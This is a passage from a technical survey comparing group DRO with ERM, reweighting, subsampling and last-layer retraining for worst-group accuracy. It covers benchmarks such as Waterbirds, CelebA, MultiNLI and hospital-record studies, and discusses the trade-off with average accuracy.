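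The standard Waterbirds run is harder to reconcile with the theorem, and so is a result from Wang and colleagues. They trained ResNet50 on 2% of the CelebA training data, with 33 examples in the smallest group, until it fitted every example, without a strong penalty or early stopping. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 43.1% for ERM and 60.4% for group DRO, with standard errors of 2.9 and 2.4 points, so group DRO kept a 17-point advantage even though the network fitted its training data. Fixed weights inversely proportional to group size gave 43.1%, the same as ERM, as the theorem would predict. The paper also lists the same standard error for both, which may be a copying error, but their average accuracies were also close, at 79.6% for ERM and 79.3% for fixed weights.

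ResNet50 is outside the theorem's conditions. It is convolutional, its ReLU activations are not smooth, and its features change during training. A second possible reason is that training ended long before the limit. Let z be an example's margin, the model's score for the correct class relative to the other. When z is large, cross-entropy is close to e^(−z), and a weight of w changes it to

$$w \, e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

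A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. At a training loss of 0.001, the margin is about 6.9, so this difference still matters. It becomes negligible only when margins reach the hundreds, and margins grow with the logarithm of the number of steps because the gradient shrinks as fast as the loss. In Zhai's version of the six-digit experiment with cross-entropy, training halted when the losses became so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The unit vectors for the group DRO and ERM parameter directions still differed by about 0.06.

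I think the theorem explains why the weights lose influence over a long training run, but I wouldn't use it to predict how a particular network will behave.

### Why early stopping helps

If the weights change the path training takes but not the solution it eventually reaches, it matters when training stops. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

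They use a simplified model to explain why the network learns to distinguish common classes before rare ones. In this model, the network can choose each example's features freely and training minimises squared error. The time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to its strength in the table of labels, which grows with the square root of the number of examples in those classes. If common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long to distinguish between rare classes as between common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the two times equal. Training reaches the same solution with or without these weights.

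This fits the results on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy with early stopping was 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO. ERM had not yet learned the rare combination when training ended. However, the analysis covers fixed class weights, while group DRO's weights start equal and take time to change. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on photographs, likewise found that weights affected predictions early in training and that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect.

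### Changing the loss instead

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the exponential tail of cross-entropy, and not from overparameterisation itself. They keep a logistic loss for small margins but replace the tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, roughly 1/z^α. A weight of w then has a different effect:

$$\frac{w}{z^\alpha} = \Big( \frac{z}{w^{1/\alpha}} \Big)^{-\alpha}$$

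With α = 1, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin is. This reduction grows with the margin, so the weights still affect a linear classifier's direction in the limit.

The weights have to be larger than usual. If the training examples are all at right angles to one another and α = 1, the limiting margins are proportional to the cube roots of the weights. When one class has ten times as many examples, each rare example needs ten times the margin for the classes to have equal influence, which takes a weight of 1,000. Wang and colleagues prove that, for two clusters of points in many dimensions, the test error can approach zero as the problem grows if the weights are near the cube of the imbalance ratio. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in this setting when the imbalance is severe.

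They then trained ResNet50 on the small CelebA sample until it fitted every example. The table gives average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

| Loss | No weights | Inverse group size | Inverse group size, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Polynomial tail | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |

The weights helped only when the loss had a polynomial tail. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.5% with that loss, compared with 60.4% with cross-entropy. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive. Early stopping raised the average more, since cross-entropy with inverse-size weights reached 84.9% when training stopped at the best validation score. The new loss seems most useful when a network has to fit all its training data, and there are few reasons to require this.

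Another approach changes the model's scores before they enter the loss. The vector-scaling loss multiplies the scores by constants that depend on the group and then adds other constants. According to Zhai and colleagues, only the multiplication changes where training ends. The added constants, like ordinary weights, affect only how training gets there. In Wang and colleagues' test, this loss combined with group DRO reached 58.2% on the worst group, no better than cross-entropy with group DRO.

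### Fine-tuned pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 and BERT models, so pretraining alone does not prevent the problem. Newer networks behave similarly. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 image network on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments until the training loss was about 0.001. They balanced the classes by sampling or weighting the smaller class more heavily. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy at first, but as training continued, accuracy collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent most of the collapse. The experiment used fixed class weights, so it tests the same mechanism as the theorem but not group DRO itself.

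LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, whose examples the network sees repeatedly. *FairDropout* (2025) supports that explanation with a more direct test. It identified the neurons that mattered most for individual minority examples and switched them off. This raised worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases, as one would expect if those neurons had stored only particular examples.

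LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only when the models were fine-tuned with a suitable form of class balancing.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO could correct networks after ordinary training, even though such networks may have almost no training loss left to reduce. Group DRO noticeably raised accuracy averaged over groups on most datasets. It generally gained more than retraining only the last layer on a small subset of the data, but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, the original network misclassified nearly all the minority examples, and the corrected one classified about half of them correctly but lost some accuracy on the majority.

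Many developers now leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its features. This classifier has far fewer parameters than CelebA has images, so it usually cannot fit them all, and the group weights still affect what it learns. Small groups still need protection, because under ERM the unavoidable errors will fall on them. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) used ERM to train a linear classifier on features from CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model pretrained on images and captions. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.6% and worst-group accuracy was 65.9%. On CelebA, they were 94.7% and 28.3%.

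If the pretrained network has already fitted the images used to train a new last layer, that layer may separate them perfectly, and the effect of the loss weights fades again. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) avoids this by retraining the last layer on held-out data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights when the last layer has too few parameters to fit all the training data.

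*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) refitted the last layers of four pretrained networks. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for ERM, and the robust methods' averages ranged from 63% to 95%. However, these figures exclude 33 of the 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a floor, which differed between training methods. Excluding these runs raises the reported worst-group accuracy, so the ranges cannot show how reliable the robust methods are or how far they improve on ERM.

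The choice of groups also affects how well group DRO works with a pretrained vision model. In one test on cell images in *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), group DRO scored 52.5% with groups based on cell line and 42.3% with groups based on the plate that held the sample. The paper concludes that groups must be relevant to the task and that dividing the data too finely prevents effective robust training.

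## Tests against simpler ways of balancing the data

Group DRO changes the group weights throughout training, which adds a step size to tune and lets the weights lag behind the losses. A simpler approach balances the groups before training starts, by giving each group a fixed weight or by discarding examples from the larger groups. If this protected the worst group equally well, there would be little reason to use group DRO.

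### What fixed weights can achieve in theory

For convex losses, some fixed weights always reproduce the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for continuous losses when the allowed parameters and the allowed mixtures form closed, bounded and convex sets. At the equilibrium of the game between the model and the weights, the model has the lowest possible loss for the weights it faces, so training on those weights from the start has the same solution. If the losses are smooth and the solution θ* is not at the edge of the allowed range, the weighted slopes of the group losses cancel there:

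$$\sum_g q_g \, \nabla L_g(\theta^*) = 0$$

In the earlier one-parameter example, the losses are θ² and (1 − θ)² + 0.4, and the minimax solution is θ* = 0.7. The slopes there are 1.4 and −0.6, so they cancel only if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. This calculation doesn't use group sizes. The usual fixed weights, which are inversely proportional to group size, give both groups the same influence and leave the worst-group loss at 0.65 instead of 0.49. Finding better weights requires the slopes at θ*, but if θ* is already known, the weights are unnecessary.

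Even with the right weights, training may not reach the minimax solution, because the weighted loss can have other minima. Suppose the two groups' losses are θ and 1 − θ, for θ between 0 and 1. The minimax solution is θ = 0.5, and equal weights satisfy the condition. But the equally weighted loss is 0.5 for every θ, so training could end at θ = 0, where the second group's loss is 1.

Without convexity, the right weights may not exist, as in the two-point counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues. Suppose, for example, that one model has a loss of 0 on the first example and 1 on the second, another has the reverse, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. With equal weights, either specialised model has a weighted loss of 0.5, lower than the compromise's 0.6. Unequal weights lower the loss of one specialised model further, so weighted training never selects the compromise.

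A neural network's loss is not convex, so theory does not rule out that adaptive weights do better, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Equal weights against adaptive weights

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upweighting, which draws training examples from every group with equal probability. Their group DRO algorithm samples the same way, so upweighting amounts to group DRO with q held at equal values. For each method, they searched over penalty strengths and kept the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

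| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 88.9% ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% ± 1.6 | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 77.7% ± 1.4 |

On the two image datasets, equal weights achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. The remaining difference is about twice its standard error on Waterbirds and one and a half times on CelebA, but these errors account only for the limited number of test images, not for variation between training runs. On Waterbirds, group DRO could also use the adjustment for group size. Without it, group DRO reached 84.6% with a strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below the 88.0% for equal weights. The size adjustment may therefore explain group DRO's lead on Waterbirds better than the changing weights do.

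On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO gained 11 points. The smallest of the six groups makes up 0.7% of the training data, but upweighting gives it a sixth of the draws, about 23 times its share. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting overemphasised this group at the expense of the others.

### A larger comparison on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods and a wider search over settings. For each of seven methods on each of four datasets, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty strength, batch size and other settings. They trained each combination five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. They selected the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation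 over the five runs. Just Train Twice, one of the methods that work without group labels in training, gives extra weight to examples that a briefly trained model misclassified.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
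| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

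Group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and slightly less than group subsampling's 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues compared the three methods that use group labels in training and found a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI.

Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, against 39 for group DRO. Subsampling also depended much less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, subsampling's mean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, against 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. This fits the theory of overparameterised models, since reweighting, unlike discarding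 examples, doesn't change which data the network has to fit.

Balancing classes without regard to groups can remove the examples that matter most for worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, class subsampling discards landbirds at random, which would cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling because its average worst-group accuracy was lower than ERM's.

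They offer a tentative explanation for the result on MultiNLI. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features to do well, however it uses those words. Full balancing removes a weak shortcut but makes poor use of the training data. Group subsampling leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Group reweighting keeps all the pairs available, but its best run stopped after two passes through the data. If each pass draws as many examples as the training set contains, that run used each pair in the smallest group about 45 times and left out more than a third of the largest group. Group DRO, by contrast, can give a group extra weight only while its loss is high.

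The lost data cannot be the whole explanation, because subsampling did well on Waterbirds with only 224 images. A pretrained image network probably needs few examples to tell two kinds of bird apart, while judging whether one sentence follows from another takes many more. Idrissi and colleagues point out that this result suggests that some of these benchmarks are too easy or that reweighting makes poor use of the remaining examples.

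### Choosing a model needs group labels

ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for a network trained to convergence. Choosing the model by worst-group accuracy explains only part of the difference, because ERM reached only 63.7% when Sagawa and colleagues did this in their comparison with upweighting. The rest probably comes from the wider search. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images, while Idrissi and colleagues also tried much smaller ones, and their best ERM setting used batches of four and about 257 passes through the data. Small batches make the updates noisier, which can act as regularisation. But ERM's best setting on CelebA used batches of 128 and still reached 79.7%, so batch size is not a general explanation. Neither paper tests the possible causes separately.

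Model selection depends heavily on group labels in the validation data. Idrissi and colleagues repeated it using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
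| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM with group labels only in the validation set reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO with group labels only in the training set. Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model because a small group barely affects it. When to stop training also matters, because worst-group accuracy under reweighting and group DRO often peaked early and then fell. Someone who can label only a few thousand examples should therefore label validation data first.

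Choosing models by a criterion that needs only the ordinary class labels may recover some of the lost performance. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class was surprisingly effective. This rules out models that do poorly on a rare class, but it can miss a failing group within a class. In the CelebA training data, men are fewer than 6% of the blond people, so accuracy on the blond class mostly reflects accuracy on women.

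Group labels do not help much if the validation set contains too few examples of the group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this case with datasets of 1,000 images. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images, so validation accuracy on it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one test, models had to recognise smiling faces when a watermark was correlated with the answer. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with imperfect labels from an automatic clustering method. Worse labels are unlikely to have helped, so the difference mostly shows how unreliable it was to select models using two validation images per minority group.

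### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining also balances the data, but only when it fits the last layer. It first trains the whole network with ERM, then replaces the last layer with a new one fitted to held-out data, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out data has the same number of examples from each group. The method relies on ERM having learned useful features, such as the shape of the bird, even if the original last layer gave too much weight to the background. It requires group labels only for the held-out data, and fitting a linear layer takes little computation.

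Later work reported gains even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which was hard to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found little sign that networks squeeze the features of each class together within the usual training time. They had first suspected that retraining helps because fresh data avoids this squeezing. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data, and compared the results with ERM on all the data. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and gave no clear advantage when the balance was the same.

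The earlier gains had other sources. The Waterbirds validation set is better balanced across groups than the training set, so retraining on it improves group balance even when that isn't the aim. Some methods also gave more weight to held-out examples on which the first model did poorly, which favours minority groups. Retraining could also make up for a badly chosen first stage. When ERM with upweighted classes did poorly on CelebA, retraining the last layer on class-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to about that of the best class-balanced ERM model.

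MultiNLI was again the exception, with ERM achieving higher worst-group accuracy than any version of retraining with the usual group proportions. In the experiment with controlled ratios, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues point to earlier work in which the best mixture for MultiNLI overrepresented the majority groups. If so, equal balance is the wrong target for this dataset, which would explain why three fixed methods (reweighting, subsampling and retraining) all fall short there.

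Exact balance may be unnecessary elsewhere too. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) used gradients to choose an unequal mixture of groups, which replaced a balanced retraining set of the same size. With this mixture, four retraining methods kept or improved their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. This is useful when minority examples are expensive to collect.

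Retraining needs enough minority examples to fit a new layer. In the tests with eight training images per minority group, it had only 32 images in total on most datasets. Group DRO, which updated the whole network, had higher worst-group accuracy than retraining in seven of nine comparisons, averaging 48.4% against retraining's 35.8%. However, the test put retraining at a disadvantage because the new layer was fitted to images that the network had already seen. A third method did better than both, at 63.4%. It generated altered versions of the images and had them labelled by a model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. The labelled images gave it information about the minority groups that reweighting eight images per group could not provide.

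### Few gains on hospital records

The largest negative result comes from medicine. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three databases of hospital records, with 212,140, 21,139 and 30,680 patients. For the largest, they predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For the other two, which cover intensive care, they predicted only death in hospital. They defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

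The study compared ordinary training on all patients (pooled ERM) with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group performance, and five forms of DRO. For each group, it measured the loss, the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk), and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not.

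With few exceptions, no alternative improved on pooled ERM for any group, including the worst. For predicting death in the largest database, DRO's only improvement was a slightly lower calibration error for patients aged 75 to 90. When the groups were age bands, DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. Balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003, but the fixed methods did not give consistent gains either, although they typically did better than DRO.

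Unavoidable loss probably explains part of the harm to younger patients. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted each group's average risk for everyone in it would have a loss of 0.171 for the older patients and 0.037 for the younger ones. DRO on raw loss would therefore favour the older group even if the model predicted both equally well. In line with this, the form of DRO that subtracts this baseline loss did the least damage. The form that compared groups by AUC did the most damage. AUC is hard to estimate for the youngest patients, since only about 170 of the 24,638 aged 18 to 29 died.

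Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require more patients from it, or additional measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. They acknowledge that they mostly trained flexible models on large datasets without extreme imbalance, and that they did not study groups defined by combined characteristics, such as older Black women. Their estimates for small groups were also imprecise, so they could have missed real improvements. They chose the network's size, learning rate and dropout for pooled ERM and kept the same values for DRO. This may have put group DRO at a disadvantage, because it often needs stronger regularisation than ERM.

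The definition of the groups may matter even more. The models received each patient's age and sex as inputs, and in the largest database also race and ethnicity. A flexible model can then learn a different rule for each group, so improving predictions for one group need not worsen them for another. With unlimited data, such a model would make the same predictions under any choice of positive group weights. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the groups combine the background with the label, so a photograph's group cannot be determined without also determining its label. Changing the group proportions there changes how likely a bird on land is to be a waterbird, and therefore what the model should predict for an unclear photograph.

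Another medical study, by Konti and colleagues, supports the advice to collect better information. It used data from four cardiology hospitals that had recorded different tests. When a model used only the tests common to all four, worst-group accuracy was 64.4% with ERM and 65.9% with group DRO. A different shared model, which used every available test and fixed weights based on group frequency, reached 75.7%. The models also differed in design, but the extra tests seem to have mattered far more than the choice of weights.

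Fixed weights are also risky when group sizes are very unequal. The groups in Konti and colleagues' breast-imaging data ranged from 65 to 73,040 records, so weighting by inverse frequency gives a record in the smallest group more than 1,100 times the weight of one in the largest. The fixed-weight model had a worst-group accuracy of 64.5% but a worst-group loss of 3.69, a sign of very confident mistakes. Their method, which trains adaptively on excess loss, had a worst-group accuracy of 62.2% and a loss of 1.05. The two methods again used different networks, so the weights may not be the main cause of the difference in loss.

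### Hospitals, cameras and countries absent from training

A harder test uses groups that never appear in the training data. Group DRO gives no guarantee for such groups, but a model that works for every hospital in the training data might also work better at a new one. The WILDS collection contains several such tests, and Jeong and colleagues gathered results for three of them from earlier work.

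| Task | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images from a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.8% ± 7.2 | 68.4% ± 7.3 |
| Animals photographed by new wildlife cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Wealth from satellite images of new countries | Correlation | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.07 |
| The same, worst group | Correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |

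Group DRO scored lower than ERM in every comparison, but only the difference for wildlife cameras is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The F1 score combines the proportion of a species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. On the tissue images, starting ERM from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 84.2%, a much larger change than the difference between ERM and group DRO.

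These results are consistent with earlier work. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of tests on unseen domains, and found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as methods designed for such domains. Zhai describes a large study in which reweighting was no better than ERM on most real datasets, and which attributed earlier gains to poorly tuned ERM baselines. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, which used groups that were present in training, better tuning also narrowed the gap, but ERM remained seven points behind group DRO on average.

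### Which datasets benefit from adaptive weights

Jeong and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, and it separates these cases well. They tested ERM, group DRO and many other methods on eight datasets from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift, NICO++ and Living17 contain photographs of animals or objects in varied forms or settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

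| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Resampling | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| CheXpert | 50.2% | 75.7% | 75.3% | 71.7% | 74.5% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 86.9% | 77.7% | 91.0% | 78.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 68.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
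| NICO++ | 37.6% | 41.9% | 40.0% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Living17 | 28.2% | 28.2% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Mean | 57.6% | 68.7% | 67.8% | 66.2% | 67.4% |

Group DRO improved on ERM by almost ten points on average, but so did reweighting and resampling. MultiNLI is the only dataset where group DRO beat all three simpler methods. The other differences between group DRO and the fixed methods are hard to interpret, because reweighting and resampling differ by nine points on Waterbirds even though they have the same effect on the average gradient. Tuning and each method's behavior during training can therefore produce differences that large.

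Reweighting, resampling and group DRO all helped most on CelebA and CheXpert, where ERM left a large gap. The CheXpert result also shows that these methods can help on medical data. In this benchmark, each group combines an attribute with a label, so a model that rarely predicts an uncommon label has low accuracy on some group. Balancing can fix this by making the model predict that label more readily. Pfohl and colleagues' measures would not improve with such a change, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and calibration error rises if the predicted risks become too high. The choice of measure may therefore explain some of the disagreement between the medical results.

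Group DRO gained nothing on NICO++ and Living17, where the test data includes attributes or combinations that the training data lacked. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that existing methods help with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others. Most of the methods that Jo and colleagues compared had similar trouble with changes within a known group.

Adaptive weights can also fail on small datasets. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that, with a large step size, nearly all the weight can end up on one difficult group. It adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equal values, which makes the method a compromise between group DRO and upweighting.

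For groups that combine a label with an attribute, these results suggest trying group subsampling or reweighting first. Group DRO is worth the extra tuning when equal balance does badly, as it does on MultiNLI, but one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. Even on MultiNLI, it is unclear whether the weights need to keep changing during training or only need to reach better values than equal ones. The comparisons above fix the groups at equal weights or equal sizes, so training a new network with q fixed at the values that group DRO settled on would help to answer this.

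## What protecting the worst group costs on average

Group DRO often raises accuracy on a rare group while lowering it on the common ones. Because the common groups supply most of the data, even a small drop on them lowers average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues measured this drop in the comparison where they tuned ERM, equal group weights and group DRO. The averages below are for test data with the same group proportions as the training data.

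| Dataset | ERM, average | Equal weights, average | Group DRO, average | Average cost of group DRO | Worst-group gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 3.5 points | 27.7 points |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 2.0 points | 41.1 points |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 1.4 points | 11.3 points |

On Waterbirds, the average error rate rose from 3.0% to 6.5%, while the worst group's error rate fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. The standard errors of the average error rates are at most 0.3 points, so the choice of test examples does not explain the increase in average error.

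Most of the drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds seems to come from the adjustment for group size. With a strong L2 penalty and no adjustment, group DRO had an average accuracy of 96.6%, 0.7 points below the standard ERM network, and its worst-group accuracy was 24.6 points higher. Adding the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

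### The Pareto frontier

With two groups, each possible model can be plotted as a point, with group 1's loss on the horizontal axis and group 2's on the vertical axis. A point further down and to the left is better for both groups. The Pareto frontier is the lower-left edge of these points. For a model on the frontier, no other model is at least as good for every group and better for one. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, describe such a model as doing "no unnecessary harm", because lowering one group's loss would raise another's.

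The frontier is easy to calculate for the coin-toss example, where a model is just the probability r that it gives to class 1.

| r | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (ERM) | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.780 | 0.568 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.714 | 0.612 |
| 0.50 (group DRO) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.714 | 0.815 |

The frontier runs from r = 0.5 towards r = 1. A model with r = 0.4 is not on it, because r = 0.5 is better for both groups.

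Moving from r = 0.75 to r = 0.70 lowers the worst group's loss by 0.057 and raises the average loss by only 0.006. Moving from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers the worst group's loss by 0.020 and raises the average by 0.081. Whenever the losses are smooth, the early steps raise the average only slightly, because ERM has already minimized it and small changes to the model barely affect the average near its minimum. This is why the earlier cap on the group weights kept most of the protection with a much smaller increase in average loss than full protection requires.

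### When a trade-off must exist

The coin-toss groups share an input but need different predictions. Martinez and colleagues generalise this case. With unlimited data and no limit on the model, the predictor with the lowest weighted cross-entropy is

$$P_q(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_g q_g \, P_g(x) \, P_g(y \mid x)}{\sum_g q_g \, P_g(x)}$$

Here P_g(x) measures how common input x is in group g, and P_g(y | x) is the probability of label y for that input in that group. The prediction is a compromise between the groups' label probabilities. Each group's loss is its unavoidable loss plus a penalty for the distance between the prediction and that group's label probabilities. Only the penalty depends on q.

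The penalty disappears if every group has the same label probabilities for each input, because q then cancels out of the formula. It also disappears if the group can be identified from the input, as it could for the hospital records. In both cases every group reaches its lowest possible loss, so the frontier is a single point.

Even when the input reveals the group, a model can be too simple to avoid a trade-off between groups. Suppose an outcome rises with age in one group and falls with age in the other. A linear model with a single slope for age cannot fit both trends, but a model with a separate slope for each group can.

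In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) used a generative network to make extra training images and tested the effect on CelebA, averaging over 32 facial attributes. When the groups were men and women, the extra images raised accuracy on the worse-served group from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. The gains are small, but neither group had to lose accuracy for the other to improve.

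When the four groups combined gender with the attribute to be predicted, generating extra images for whichever group was doing worst raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. As on Waterbirds, the group can be determined from the input only if the label can be too, so predicting the rarer label more readily helps the groups with that label and hurts the others.

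Better features or more varied data can improve the whole trade-off between average and worst-group loss. Reweighting can occasionally help every group too, as when DoReMi's data mixture improved a language model on every domain.

### The cost depends on which average

Martinez and colleagues trained a network on intensive care notes to predict whether patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome. Their minimax method raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6% but lowered accuracy over all patients from 89.5% to 76.2%. The average of the eight group accuracies, which counts each group equally, rose from 61.9% to 78.3%.

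On US census data, where the groups were combinations of gender and ethnicity and did not depend on the label, the minimax method barely changed average or worst-group accuracy. For logistic regression, average accuracy was 84.7% with ERM and 84.5% with the minimax method, and worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with both.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 should be read with the same care. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) averages accuracy over groups. On Waterbirds, training with CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1%, and the average stayed at 90.7%. This is consistent with the 3.5-point drop in average accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found, because rare groups count for much more in an average over groups than in an average over examples.

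In a single run on Waterbirds in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), rebalancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the two majority groups each lost one to two points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, majority accuracy fell on one version of an artificial dataset but not on a second, although group DRO made the network less confident on both.

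*FAST-CAD* (2025) trained a stroke-diagnosis system with group DRO and an additional fairness penalty. Of the six penalty strengths it tried, a low one of 0.1 gave the best balance. At that strength, overall AUC was 92.5%, and the largest difference between any two of the 12 patient subgroups was 3.1 points. The experiment varied the penalty but not group DRO, so it does not measure how group DRO itself affects average performance.

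### A break-even calculation for Waterbirds

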